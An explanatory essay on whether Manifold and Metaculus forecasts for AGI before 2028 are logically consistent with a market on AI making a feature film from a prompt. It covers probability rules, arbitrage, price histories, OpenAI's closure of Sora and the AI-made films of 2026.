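# Consistency between AGI timelines and forecasts of narrower AI milestones

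## What it takes for two forecasts to be consistent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Forecasting websites collect the public's probabilities for when AGI will arrive and for narrower milestones, such as an AI system making a full-length film from a single written prompt. A forecast about AGI and a forecast about a milestone may each look reasonable alone but be inconsistent with each other, because a machine that can do any intellectual task can presumably reach the milestone too.

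Someone can consistently expect AGI within a few years and doubt that AI will make a good film by the end of 2028. "Within a few years" may mean 2031. An AGI might also exist for months before anyone uses it to make a film, or whoever judges the film might think it bad. But if the same person is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, the two beliefs start to conflict, and we can calculate how much from the probabilities the person gives.

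### Where the numbers come from

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Manifold runs such markets with a play currency, mana, that can't be exchanged for cash. When a question resolves, each correct share pays one mana and each wrong one pays nothing, so a share's price can be read as a probability. If a share costs 0.5 mana and a trader thinks the event is 60% likely, she expects to make 0.1 mana per share. Her buying pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it has gone too high can bet the other way.

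A single bet moves a market's price further when fewer shares are available to trade. *Maniswap*, by Manifold Markets, illustrates this with a simple market in which a program holds a pool of 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares. The market's probability is the number of NO shares divided by the total, which is 2/5, or 40%. When a trader spends $1 on YES, the program turns the dollar into one new share of each kind, making 4 YES and 3 NO. It then gives the trader 2 YES shares, which returns the product of the two numbers to its original value of 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO, so the $1 bet has raised the probability from 40% to 3/5, or 60%. The same bet would have moved a larger pool less, which is a reason to give less weight to prices in thinly traded markets.

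Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading shares. The site publishes the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. In the site's own example, three people at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%, which falls to 50% when the forecaster at 60% withdraws. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site "is not a prediction market". This matters for consistency because a trader on Manifold who spots two prices that cannot both be right can profit from bets that bring them back into line, while the same person on Metaculus can only enter her own forecasts and hope to shift the median.

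A probability on Metaculus or Manifold is the probability that a question resolves yes, which is close to the probability that the event happens but not always the same. Metaculus administrators decide the outcome by applying the question's written rules, called resolution criteria, which the site describes as "akin to a legal contract". If the facts stay unclear or the question turns out to rest on a false assumption, they cancel it and score nobody. On Manifold, the person who created the market resolves it and may use their own judgement, though moderators overturn a decision in exceptional cases. Manifold gives "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" as an example of a perfectly good question. A price of 30% on that market is a forecast of what its creator will say about their own year.

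### The rules of probability that linked forecasts must obey

A set of forecasts is consistent, or coherent, if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Consistency is a weaker requirement than accuracy. For example, someone who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day in the Sahara is consistent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but inaccurate, because it rarely rains there.

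The rule that matters most for AGI and milestones concerns events that require other events. To win Wimbledon, a tennis player must reach the final. Every way of winning the title is also a way of reaching the final, so the title cannot be the likelier of the two. In general, if A cannot happen without B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Under the implication rule, if one event requires another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. For example, a forecaster who gives a player a 40% chance of winning the title must give her at least a 40% chance of reaching the final.

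If A requires B, then B must be at least as likely as A, but it can be much more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a player a 5% chance of winning the title. Her chance of reaching the final could be 5%, 50%, or even 95% if she always meets the same nearly unbeatable opponent there. But if she has a 10% chance of reaching the final, she has at most a 10% chance of winning the title. Similarly, if AGI by a given date required a good AI film by that date, anyone confident of AGI would have to be confident of the film, and anyone who doubted the film would have to doubt AGI at least as much. Someone who doubted AGI could either doubt the film or be confident of it, since a narrower system might make it first.

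Strict requirements are rare outside sport, and most of the interesting pairs have exceptions. Heavy snow usually closes the village school, but sometimes the ploughs come early. With exceptions, the rule becomes

P(A) ≤ P(B) + P(A without B).

Someone who gives heavy snow tomorrow a 60% chance and a school closure a 20% chance must give at least a 40% chance to heavy snow with the school open. These forecasts are consistent, but they imply a substantive claim about how well ploughs will clear the roads, and that claim needs support. Likewise, a forecaster who gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 60% chance and the film question a 20% chance of resolving yes must give at least a 40% chance to AGI arriving by then and the film question resolving no. That is at least two-thirds of the cases in which AGI arrives by the deadline, a large share to explain as exceptions.

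The same forecaster can say more by using conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A happens, and the law of total probability ties it to the plain forecasts:

P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the forecaster trusts the snowploughs and gives a 30% chance of closure if it snows heavily and 5% if it does not, since a boiler might burst. Then the chance of closure is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, so the forecasts of 60% for heavy snow and 20% for closure are consistent. The formula is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so the chance of closure must lie between 5% and 30%, whatever the chance of heavy snow. A forecaster who held those conditional probabilities and put closure at 35% would be inconsistent.

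Metaculus collects exactly these numbers through its conditional pairs. Each pair takes one existing question as the "parent" and another as the "child", and forecasters give the probability of the child given each possible answer to the parent. When the parent resolves, the site scores the forecast for the answer that occurred and annuls the other. For example, if the parent asks whether there will be heavy snow and there is, the forecast conditional on no heavy snow is never tested.

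Sometimes a forecaster has given P(A) and P(B) and nothing about how they are related. Even then the chance that both happen has a floor and a ceiling, which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include in their table of checks:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Suppose a rail strike tomorrow has a 70% chance and rain has a 60% chance. Any chance of both happening from 30% to 60% is consistent with those forecasts. It must be at least 30% because the two chances add up to 130%, and the chance of at least one happening cannot exceed 100%. It cannot be more than 60% because both can happen only if it rains. If the strike and the rain are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. A shared cause that makes both more likely would raise it towards 60%.

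### Why breaking the rules costs money

The classic argument for obeying these rules is that a person who breaks them, and who is willing to bet on their beliefs, will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to "Truth and Probability", an essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it at length in the 1930s. In the encyclopedia's example, a person believes a statement to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, so she spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1 either way.

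The implication rule works the same way. If shares in a player winning Wimbledon trade at 40 cents and shares in her reaching the final trade at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share in her winning, buy one share in her reaching the final, and keep the ten-cent difference.

| What happens | Share in the final pays the trader | Share in the title costs the trader | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
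| She goes out before the final | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| She loses the final | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| She wins the title | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The trader cannot lose, so this set of bets is an arbitrage. In a well-run market it should not last, because traders who make these bets push the two prices back into order. In practice, small gaps can survive because each purchase moves the price against the buyer, as in the pool of five shares above, and the stake may be locked up for years until both questions resolve. Traders in a play-money market have little reason to tie up their mana until 2029 for a two-point gap.

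Ramsey's deeper objection to inconsistent beliefs applies even to people who never bet, or who never meet a bookmaker sharp enough to exploit them. Someone whose beliefs break the rules will choose differently when the same options are presented differently, which Ramsey thought absurd. The woman in the encyclopedia's example values a certain dollar at $1.02 when it is split into two bets and at $1 when it is whole.

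### Deadlines have to match

A forecast of when something will happen is a curve that gives, for every date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date when the curve reaches 50%. It is convenient to quote but leaves out the rest of the curve.

Suppose three forecasters all have a median date for AGI of the end of 2031. The first might give AGI a 15% chance by the end of 2028, with the other 35 percentage points spread over the following three years. The second might give 5% by the end of 2028, and the third 40%. The shared median implies only that the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is at most 50%.

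The first forecaster expects AGI soon but doubts the film, giving AGI 15% by the end of 2028 and a good AI film 20% by the same date. Her forecasts are consistent even if AGI strictly requires the film, since 15% is less than 20%. If she had given the film 10%, she would have needed at least a 5% chance that AGI arrives by that date without the film, which is not hard to justify. A later deadline would test her forecasts more. If AGI requires the film and she gives AGI 50% by the end of 2031, she must give the film at least 50% by then. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2031, but a good AI film is still unlikely by then, has much more to explain.

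### One person, a crowd, or two different questions

People call forecasts inconsistent when one forecaster's numbers break the rules of probability, when a crowd's combined numbers break them, or when the forecasts answer two questions that only look related. Only in the first case has someone necessarily made a mistake.

Individuals often make this mistake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single and outspoken, and had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the implication rule the second option can't be more probable than the first. Yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and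 Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to resemblance, because the fuller description sounds more like Linda.

Perhaps the students had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they had broken no rule. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by having 119 other people rate each statement separately on a scale, where that reading makes little sense, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Asking people which statement they would rather bet on lowered the share to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale. Betting and training both seem to make the mistake less common, but neither eliminates it.

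People apply one form of the rule without trouble. The same paper describes a runner whose best mile that season took 4 minutes 6 seconds. None of the 96 students in the study ranked a mile under 4:00 as likelier than a mile under 4:06, but 76% ranked a mile under 4:00 with a fast second half as likelier than a mile under 4:00 alone. As with the two mile times, few people would give AGI a better chance of arriving by 2028 than by 2031. Mistakes are more likely when a story links the events, because each added step makes the story more vivid but less probable.

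Professional forecasters, as a group, also seem to judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. The other participants were asked for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination cannot happen without the suspension. This is good evidence that the added detail distorts judgement, but because no participant answered both questions, it does not show that any one of them held inconsistent beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the difference between groups a conjunction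 "error" and keep "fallacy" for people who compare the two events directly.

A crowd's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even when each member's forecasts are consistent. Metaculus notes that its medians for mutually exclusive outcomes "are not constrained to sum to 100%". For example, three forecasters might estimate the chances of three candidates for one job. The first gives them 60, 30 and 10%, the second 10, 60 and 30%, and the third 30, 10 and 60%. Each forecaster's numbers add up to 100%, but the median for every candidate is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%.

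The implication rule does hold for medians if the same people answer both questions, with the same weights, and each of them puts A no higher than B. The median for A then cannot be above the median for B. So when a site's medians break the rule, either some of its members have broken it too, or different people answered the two questions, or they answered at different times. The last two are common, since members don't have to forecast on every question.

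The remaining case is questions that use the same word to mean different things. In an early study, Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. Although this resembles the Linda mistake, they did not count it as one, because the people answering may have taken "teacher" to mean a classroom teacher. Forecasting questions have the same problem. Suppose one market on rain in Manhattan stands at 30% and resolves by the gauge in Central Park, while another stands at 45% and resolves by whether its creator's picnic got wet. A trader who buys YES in the first and NO in the second, expecting a sure profit, will lose both bets if the gauge stays dry and a shower reaches the picnic. Traders could make the same mistake with two questions that have "AGI" in the title, since one may define the term by a list of tests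 and the other may leave it to the creator's opinion.

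## The 2028 film market and the market on AGI before 2028

Manifold has one market on whether AI will be able to make a good feature film from a prompt in early 2028, and another on whether AGI will arrive before 2028. The deadlines nearly match, so we can compare the prices directly. In early 2025 the prices seemed to conflict, with AGI at 47% and the film at about 38%. By spring 2026 AGI had fallen to 15% and the film to 26%, so they no longer seemed to conflict.

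### What the two markets require

The film market grew out of a list of predictions for 1 January 2028 on Astral Codex Ten (2023), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He imagined giving an AI $2 and asking for a two-hour crossover of Star Wars and Star Trek. He gave a 2% chance that AI would be able to make films "equal in quality to existing big-budget movies" by that date, and a 40% chance that it would be able to make a short cartoon clip that roughly matched the request.

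Alexander then asked traders a slightly easier version of the question. In Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full…*, the film only has to be "more or less comparable" to a studio's, even if viewers can tell that an AI made it. The other market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, has a much broader test.

| | Film market | AGI market |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist | An AI that makes a full film from a prompt, such as a request for a 120-minute crossover | An AI that can in theory do any intellectual task a person can |
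| Standard | Roughly that of a big-budget studio film, or at least "pretty good" | Reasons, plans, solves problems, thinks abstractly and learns quickly from experience |
| Public access | Not needed, as long as someone confirms that the AI exists | Not needed, but someone must announce the AI publicly |
| Deadline | Early 2028 | Before 1 January 2028 |
| Who or what decides | Alexander | A separate Manifold market on the year of AGI, then a closer look at the details |

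Traders still argue about what counts as a prompt. In 2026, one of them proposed on Manifold that any number of AI models could work together, as long as one person could get one film from 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films from 20,000 seconds. Under this test, using a language model that writes a script and then directs a separate video model would count, but feeding in a finished script probably would not. Another trader had argued in 2025 that a prompt could be as long as the model can read.

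### How the prices moved

The table gives each market's known prices and their dates. The closest two dates are three weeks apart.

| Date | Film | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | about 30% | |
| 19 February 2024 | about 40% | |
| About 19 September 2024 | 40% | |
| Around New Year 2025 | 37–40% | |
| 4 February 2025 | | 47% |
| 3 April 2025 | | 25% |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | |
| 29 October 2025 | | 15% |
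| 4 November 2025 | | 14% |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | |
| 9 May 2026 | | 15% |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | |

The jump in February 2024 came after OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into short videos. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), Alexander described what he called the dumbest way to get from Sora to a film. A language model would write a plot summary, expand it into a hundred one-minute scenes, and pass each scene to the video model. This would not have worked at the time because the actors would have looked different from scene to scene, but he thought it needed "incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough".

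The film market's price hardly moved for more than a year afterwards. It was 40% on Manifold in September 2024 and 38% the following May. The latest price in the table, 32%, comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists Alexander's markets.

The AGI price moved much more, perhaps because far fewer people trade in that market. The AGI market had 224 traders by April 2025, while the film market had about 3,700 a month later. In the two months to 3 April 2025, the chance of AGI before 2028 fell from 47% to 25%, while the chance of AGI before 2029, which has its own market, fell only from 57% to 50%. Manifold traders had therefore moved most of the lost probability to 2028.

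On 2 November 2025 a moderator tightened the rules of the AGI market. If Manifold's market on the specific year of AGI resolves no for 2027 and every earlier year, this one now resolves no as well. If that market resolves yes for any of those years, the moderators still have to examine the details before resolving this one. The change can only make a yes less likely, but it accounts for about one point of the fall in the market's probability, if any. The probability was 15% four days before the change and 14% two days after.

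### A pair that obeys the rule

Manifold's companion market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality…*, uses *The Room*, a famously bad film, as its standard. The AI's film needs a minimally coherent plot and must be watchable without too much pain. Any AI that can make a film as good as a studio's can surely make one as bad as *The Room*, so by the implication rule the low-quality film should have at least as high a price as the high-quality one. The prices in September 2024 were consistent with this, at 68% for the low-quality film and 40% for the high-quality film.

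These prices imply a 28% chance that AI will be able to make a bad film but not a good one, and a 59% chance (0.40/0.68) that it can make a good one if it can make a bad one. One trader found it wild that the low-quality film was priced almost twice as high as the other. Another argued that the two prices should be close because writing the script is not the hard part of a Marvel film. The implication rule allows either a large or a small gap between the prices.

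### How many exceptions the prices need

In early 2025 AGI had the higher price, although AGI seems to be the harder achievement. Suppose we take AGI at 47% and the film at 38%. The chance of both is then at most 38%, so

P(film|AGI) ≤ 0.38/0.47 ≈ 0.81.

At least 9 of the 47 percentage points must therefore cover cases where AGI arrives before 2028 but the film question resolves no. That is nearly one in five of the cases where AGI arrives by then.

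This minimum assumes that AI will make the film only if AGI arrives, which is too strong because a narrower system might make it. The more probability we assign to a narrower system making the film, the less of the film's 38% is left for cases where AGI arrives.

| Chance of the film if AGI does not arrive | Chance of the film if AGI does arrive | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 9 points |
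| 10% | 70% | 14 points |
| 20% | 58% | 20 points |

Someone who accepts both prices and thinks a narrower system has a 20% chance of making the film must also believe that AGI would raise the chance to only 58%. That belief is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI that covers any intellectual task.

The 47% price for AGI is from February 2025, while the 38% price for the film is from May. The film price was probably about the same in February, because Manifold traders were buying and selling at between 37% and 40% around New Year. But the AGI price had fallen to 25% by April, which is consistent with a film price of 38%. If the markets did conflict, they did so for a few months at most, until the AGI price fell.

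By 2026 the film had the higher price, which implies some chance of the film without AGI. With AGI at 15%, the film at 26% and an 80% chance of the film if AGI arrives, AGI accounts for 0.80 × 0.15 = 12 points of the film's price. The other 14 points must come from the 85% of cases without AGI, which gives the film about a 16% chance in those cases. With the film at 32%, as in June, that chance rises to about 24%. These numbers are consistent, and they suggest that traders think a good AI film, if one is made, is more likely to come from a narrower system than from AGI.

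### A bet on the gap

A trader in February 2025 who thought the exceptions were unlikely could have bought a YES share in the film market for 0.38 mana and a NO share in the AGI market for 0.53, a total of 0.91.

If both events happen, or neither does, one of her shares pays and she gets 1 mana. If the film arrives without AGI, both shares pay and she gets 2 mana. If AGI arrives without the film, neither share pays and she loses her whole stake, so the trade is not an arbitrage.

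In the ordinary cases she makes 0.09 mana on a stake of 0.91, about 10% over nearly three years, or a little over 3% a year. If she thinks the film has no chance without AGI, a 9% chance of an exception eliminates her expected profit. She has to tie up her mana until 2028 and trust two different judges for that small return.

Manifold used to lend traders back part of the mana in their open bets so they could use it elsewhere. A trader on the low-quality film market complained that ending these loans had been "terrible for the epistemics" of five-year markets. He said that savvy traders now avoided such markets, and that he had kept his own position only because most of it came from old loans.

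Even a logical contradiction between market prices can last. On 3 April 2025 Manifold showed an 82% chance of AGI before 2041 but an 81% chance of AGI before 2042, although AGI before 2041 would also be AGI before 2042. A trader could buy NO on the earlier deadline for 0.18 mana and YES on the later one for 0.81, a total cost of 0.99, and be certain to get back at least 1 mana. But she might have to wait almost 16 years for a profit of 1%.

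Prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Alexander didn't know why the film price had dropped around the start of 2024. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader explained that a trader who was leaving Manifold had sold all their shares. Another reader suspected that nobody knew the answer and that traders were guessing what other traders would guess. If so, a trader who spots a nine-point gap cannot count on anyone else to close it.

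In this case she would not have needed to wait for 2028. By late spring of 2025 her NO share in AGI was worth about 0.75 and her film share was still worth 0.38, so she could have sold both for about 1.13 and made 24%, less any loss from her own sales lowering the prices. Anyone making the same bet then would have had to pay 1.13 for shares that usually pay out 1.

### Ways to get AGI without the film

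The 2025 prices are consistent only if there are exceptions in at least about a fifth of the cases in which AGI arrives. Some of the possible exceptions are much more plausible than others.

AGI could arrive before 2028 but too late to produce a film by the deadline. In February 2025 traders gave AGI a 14% chance before 2026 and a 47% chance before 2028, which leaves 33 points for 2026 and 2027. If we spread them evenly, the last three months of 2027 get about 4 points. A company that built AGI in November 2027 would probably use it for other things before making a film, so these late arrivals alone could account for nearly half of the 9 points. They matter more as the deadline approaches. In May 2026, with under 20 months to go, the last three months made up about 15% of the remaining time, so the same even spread would put about 15% of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2028 in those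 months.

The AGI might also be bad at video, since the AGI market's criteria cover reasoning, planning and learning but do not mention pictures or sound. However, it could use whatever video models exist when it arrives, just as a director uses cameras and editing software. The exception is therefore plausible only if those models are still poor and the AGI has no time to improve them. It is more plausible for a big-budget film, which is the work of hundreds of specialists. An AI that matches any one person has not yet matched a film crew, although its owner could run many copies at once.

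Ren and Khoja (2025), who expect powerful AI soon, seem to allow for a delay of this kind. Their *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* gives a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI can work as a remote employee on projects lasting several weeks. It also borrows Alexander's film question, but moves the date to the end of 2029 and gives it 70%. For early 2028, it asks only whether AI will be able to write the script, and gives that 70% as well. These forecasts are consistent because AI can be good at office work and scriptwriting a year or two before it can make the film.

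Another possibility is that Alexander will judge strictly. One trader predicted that he would not "bend over backwards" to resolve the market YES, and might resolve it NO even if AI films existed, if he didn't like them. A reader who had bet heavily on NO was counting on this, and wrote that a film in which characters' haircuts change in every scene would come nowhere near studio quality. Others feared that Alexander would accept a film in which the characters' legs blend together.

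How strictly the film is judged matters most if AGI is judged leniently. A machine that could do any intellectual task would be able to notice a changing haircut and redo the scene, but one that meets only a weak definition might not. In his original post, Alexander called AGI "a meaningless term" and suggested that some AI might satisfy some people's criteria by 2028 and pass almost unnoticed. If that sort of AGI counts, AGI without a good film could be the usual case. Alexander later forecast a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, defining AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and film directors could easily be in the other 10%. The AGI market's tightened rules make a lenient verdict less likely, but they were not yet in force in February 2025.

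Cost is a weak reason to expect an exception. The market's rules omit the $2 budget in Alexander's post, so an expensive film counts. In 2026 Google's Gemini Omni Flash model cost ten cents per second of video, or $720 for two hours. Even if nine-tenths of the footage were thrown away, the total would be $7,200, which is trivial for a film studio or an AI company. Training a better video model might cost far more, in which case the film would depend on whether anyone wanted to pay for the training.

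Copyright is also a weak explanation. The market's example would need permission from the owners of Star Trek and Star Wars, but it is only an example, and an equally good film about new characters would show the same ability. The AI also does not have to be public, so a company could demonstrate it privately to people Alexander trusts. Copyright could still matter indirectly, by making companies less keen to build such a system.

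If late arrivals account for 4 of the 9 points, the other exceptions must account for 5 of the remaining 43, or about one case in nine. A strict judge, poor video models and a lack of interest could together account for that many, so the prices of February 2025 were defensible for someone who thought only AGI could make the film. If narrower systems had a 10% chance of making it without AGI, the other exceptions would have to cover almost one case in four. That is hard to justify unless "AGI" means something fairly weak.

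### Would self-improving AI make the film easy?

Some traders think the exceptions are even rarer. In May 2025, days after Google released Veo 3, a video model that also produces sound, one of them argued on Manifold that AI models would soon start to improve themselves, and that he could not see what would prevent a full-length film after that. Another added that extending a video gets easier as it gets longer, because a model has to learn a great deal about how objects and people move to go from one second to one minute, but almost nothing new to go from 90 minutes to 120.

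The sceptics replied that making good clips is much easier than making a film. Veo 3 made clips of eight seconds, so a two-hour film would need 900 of them, with the same faces and voices throughout. Around New Year another trader had pointed out on Manifold that language models improve fairly predictably as they grow, but video models work differently and might not. In 2026 an automated trader, or bot, similarly argued that a studio film needs a coherent story, acting and a sense of pace over 7,200 seconds, and that improving short clips alone provides none of these. It put the chance of the film at 12–15% and bought NO at 28.5%.

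These are good reasons to doubt that a narrow video model will make the film, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AGI would. Planning a story, judging a performance and deciding where to cut are intellectual tasks, so a machine that couldn't do them would not be AGI under the market's definition. AGI also would not need a reliable video model. One trader imagined a system in which only one clip in 50 is good enough and another AI picks it out. Generating 50 times as much video would be expensive but not impossible.

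The bot gives the film a 12% chance. If it also gave AGI before 2028 a 15% chance, it would have to accept at least a 3% chance that AGI arrives without the film. That figure could be as low as 3% only if a narrower system had no chance of making the film. If the bot put the chance of the film without AGI at 5%, its estimate for the film with AGI would have to be only about 52%. Someone as sceptical about the film as the bot should probably be sceptical about AGI before 2028 as well.

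The self-improvement argument needs time, so it works for an AGI that arrives in early 2027 but much less well for one that arrives that December. It also depends on someone choosing to use the AGI to make a film. FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, called the film very unlikely by 1 January 2028, partly because it expects companies to earn more from tools for human film-makers than from films made from a single prompt. But it said a large AI company might assemble a suitable system and demonstrate it in private.

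### OpenAI closes Sora

The best evidence that companies might lose interest is OpenAI's announcement on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the company would shut down the products that used its video models and would not put video into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (PetaPixel, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business customers and coding before a possible stock market flotation. Disney dropped the deal it had agreed to in December, under which it would invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters. No money had changed hands, according to Reuters' sources cited in *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, ending $1 billion Disney deal* (Jacobs, 2026).

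OpenAI's main explanation was a shortage of computing power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company was facing "a lack of compute" and had to prioritise, but that the decision was not a "never". The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* (2026) also points to a collapse in the app's popularity, pressure over copyright, and Chinese competitors whose models were already better and cheaper. OpenAI had found short AI videos to be a poor use of its chips, but none of this suggests that it had found good AI films to be impossible.

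One trader in the film market said on Manifold that he had sold when the closure was announced and had perhaps been "a little hasty". Another bought 1,500 mana of NO, and the bot called the closure a major negative signal. These comments suggest that the closure lowered the price, but not by how much. The price was 26% on 18 April, down from 38% the previous May, but much of that fall may have come before the closure. By 10 June it had risen to 32%.

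The closure might also have brought AGI closer. One of Reuters' sources said Sora's growing demand for computing power had left OpenAI's other research teams with less. One trader in the film market concluded that the company would now pursue AGI even harder. A forecaster who agreed could lower their probability for the film and raise the one for AGI, although the two usually rise together because both depend on the pace of AI progress.

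For example, suppose she starts with the 2026 numbers: a 15% chance of AGI, an 80% chance of the film if AGI arrives and a 16% chance if it does not. After the closure she raises AGI to 17% and lowers the film's chance without AGI to 10%. The film's overall chance is now 0.80 × 0.17 + 0.10 × 0.83, or about 22%, down from 26%. She can leave the film's chance with AGI at 80% because she applies the setback only to narrower systems. That seems sensible, since a video model needs a company to keep funding it, while a company that already had AGI could return to film-making whenever it liked.

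She can raise her probability of AGI and lower her probability of the film only so far. If AGI became the likelier of the two, she would be back in the position of early 2025 and would have to explain the cases in which AGI arrives but the film does not.

The closure probably changed little. The market's probability of AGI before 2028 was 14% the previous November and 15% in May, so traders did not treat the freed computing power as a big step towards AGI. Research into video also continued. Artvoice's *Sora Is Being Shut Down By OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told CBS News the Sora team would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help robots. That work should help with some of the film's hardest problems, such as keeping objects in place when the camera turns away. The product went offline on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), while Google and xAI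 continued with their own video models. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI intended to bring it back.

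## What the AI-made films of 2026 show

People kept making long films with AI after Sora closed, and at least five feature-length films with entirely AI-generated pictures appeared in 2026. Nobody made any of them from a single prompt, so none would resolve the film market YES, but they help to show how often AGI might arrive without a film that would. That should be rare if general ability carries over to film-making, but it is much more plausible if AI can be excellent at software and mathematics while still being poor at films.

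### A film directed by language models

The most direct test came in July 2026, when a hobbyist tested whether a language model could make a feature-length film on its own. He ran a small YouTube channel, where he turned albums written by language models into music videos. For the film, he chose to adapt William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. He credited a language model with disproving the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and thought the film should be no harder.

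Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran the production, writing the storyboard and the code, instructing the other models and reviewing their work. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol did much of the routine work. Three Google video models made the clips, and other models drew reference images, generated the narration, composed the soundtrack and checked the picture and sound. In all, the hobbyist used twelve models from five companies.

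The finished film runs 6,454 seconds, about 108 minutes. It uses 849 of the 6,358 clips the video models generated, about 13%. At Gemini Omni Flash's price of ten cents a second, the footage in the film would have cost about $645 and all the generated footage about $5,146. These are estimates, since many of the clips came from another Google model, Veo 3.1.

He was willing to put his name to the film but called it a failure by the standards of films in general. One viewer found most scenes physically plausible but often could not tell why things were happening, and saw almost no continuity between cuts. Another noticed a man drop a bottle and then eat the broken glass, which had turned into a cookie.

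The hobbyist did not think agency was the obstacle. Fable 5 could work out what to do and, once he gave it permission, supervise hours of video generation, fix software faults and edit the storyboard without help. It was much worse at timing. He asked for a feature-length film of a novel that takes five hours to read aloud, but the first storyboard ran to only 49 minutes. GPT 5.6 Sol reviewed it without objecting to its length. He eventually got a storyboard of an hour and three-quarters, but Fable 5 kept making similar mistakes within scenes, such as squeezing several actions and some dialogue into an eight-second shot or writing thirty seconds of narration for forty seconds of footage.

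The language models were also weak at vision and audio, so they had trouble judging what the other models produced. When a shot or a piece of music was mediocre, Fable 5 often could not tell whether its own instructions or the other model had caused the problem. The video models also made many mistakes, such as rendering the novel's swine-things as ordinary pigs, mixing up left and right, and having characters speak each other's lines.

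The models also lost track of details over long sessions. After watching a cut, the hobbyist typically wrote about 400 lines of notes. The models usually fixed the biggest classes of problem and then stopped without checking the rest of the list, so on his third or fifth viewing he found errors he had already reported.

He could not keep generating each shot until it came out right, because a shot that failed once was much more likely to fail again. If half of all first attempts failed and each attempt were independent, only one shot in 32 would still be missing after five attempts. If half the shots were easy and the other half were beyond the video model, half would still be missing however many attempts he made. His experience was somewhere in between. This weakens one film-market trader's idea that an AI could make a good film by picking out the one clip in 50 that works.

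### Two films with human crews

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science-fiction film from China's Bona Film Group, opened in Chinese cinemas on 23 October 2026. AI generated its actors, voices and backdrops, according to The Standard's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026), but nearly 100 people worked on it for more than two years. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* that they divided the work among 17 professional functions and spent over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). They generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, made more than 100 versions of the whole film and substantially reworked all of it at least five times. Some images that looked acceptable on a phone were not good enough for a cinema screen.

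Accounts differ on who wrote the script. Volný's *Čína natočila první celovečerní film pomocí AI* (2026) credits people. The Guardian, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *Κίνα*, reported that the company used its own AI writing tool, Bowen. Both could be right if human writers worked with the tool.

Cinemas had scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the film's first day, but advance sales had reached only 65,000 yuan by the evening before, according to CNA's *China's first AI film hits cinemas but ticket sales lag*. City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reports that cinemas filled 1.1% of their seats on the first day, or about one per screening. After three weeks the film had taken 1.8 million yuan, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Feature Film Flops At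 Box Office* (2026).

Ticket sales are a poor measure of quality, though. The film had no stars, and people used to watching AI animation for free may not want to pay for it. *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated film made by a mother and son for less than 100,000 yuan, earned more than 64 million yuan, partly because the public liked the pair.

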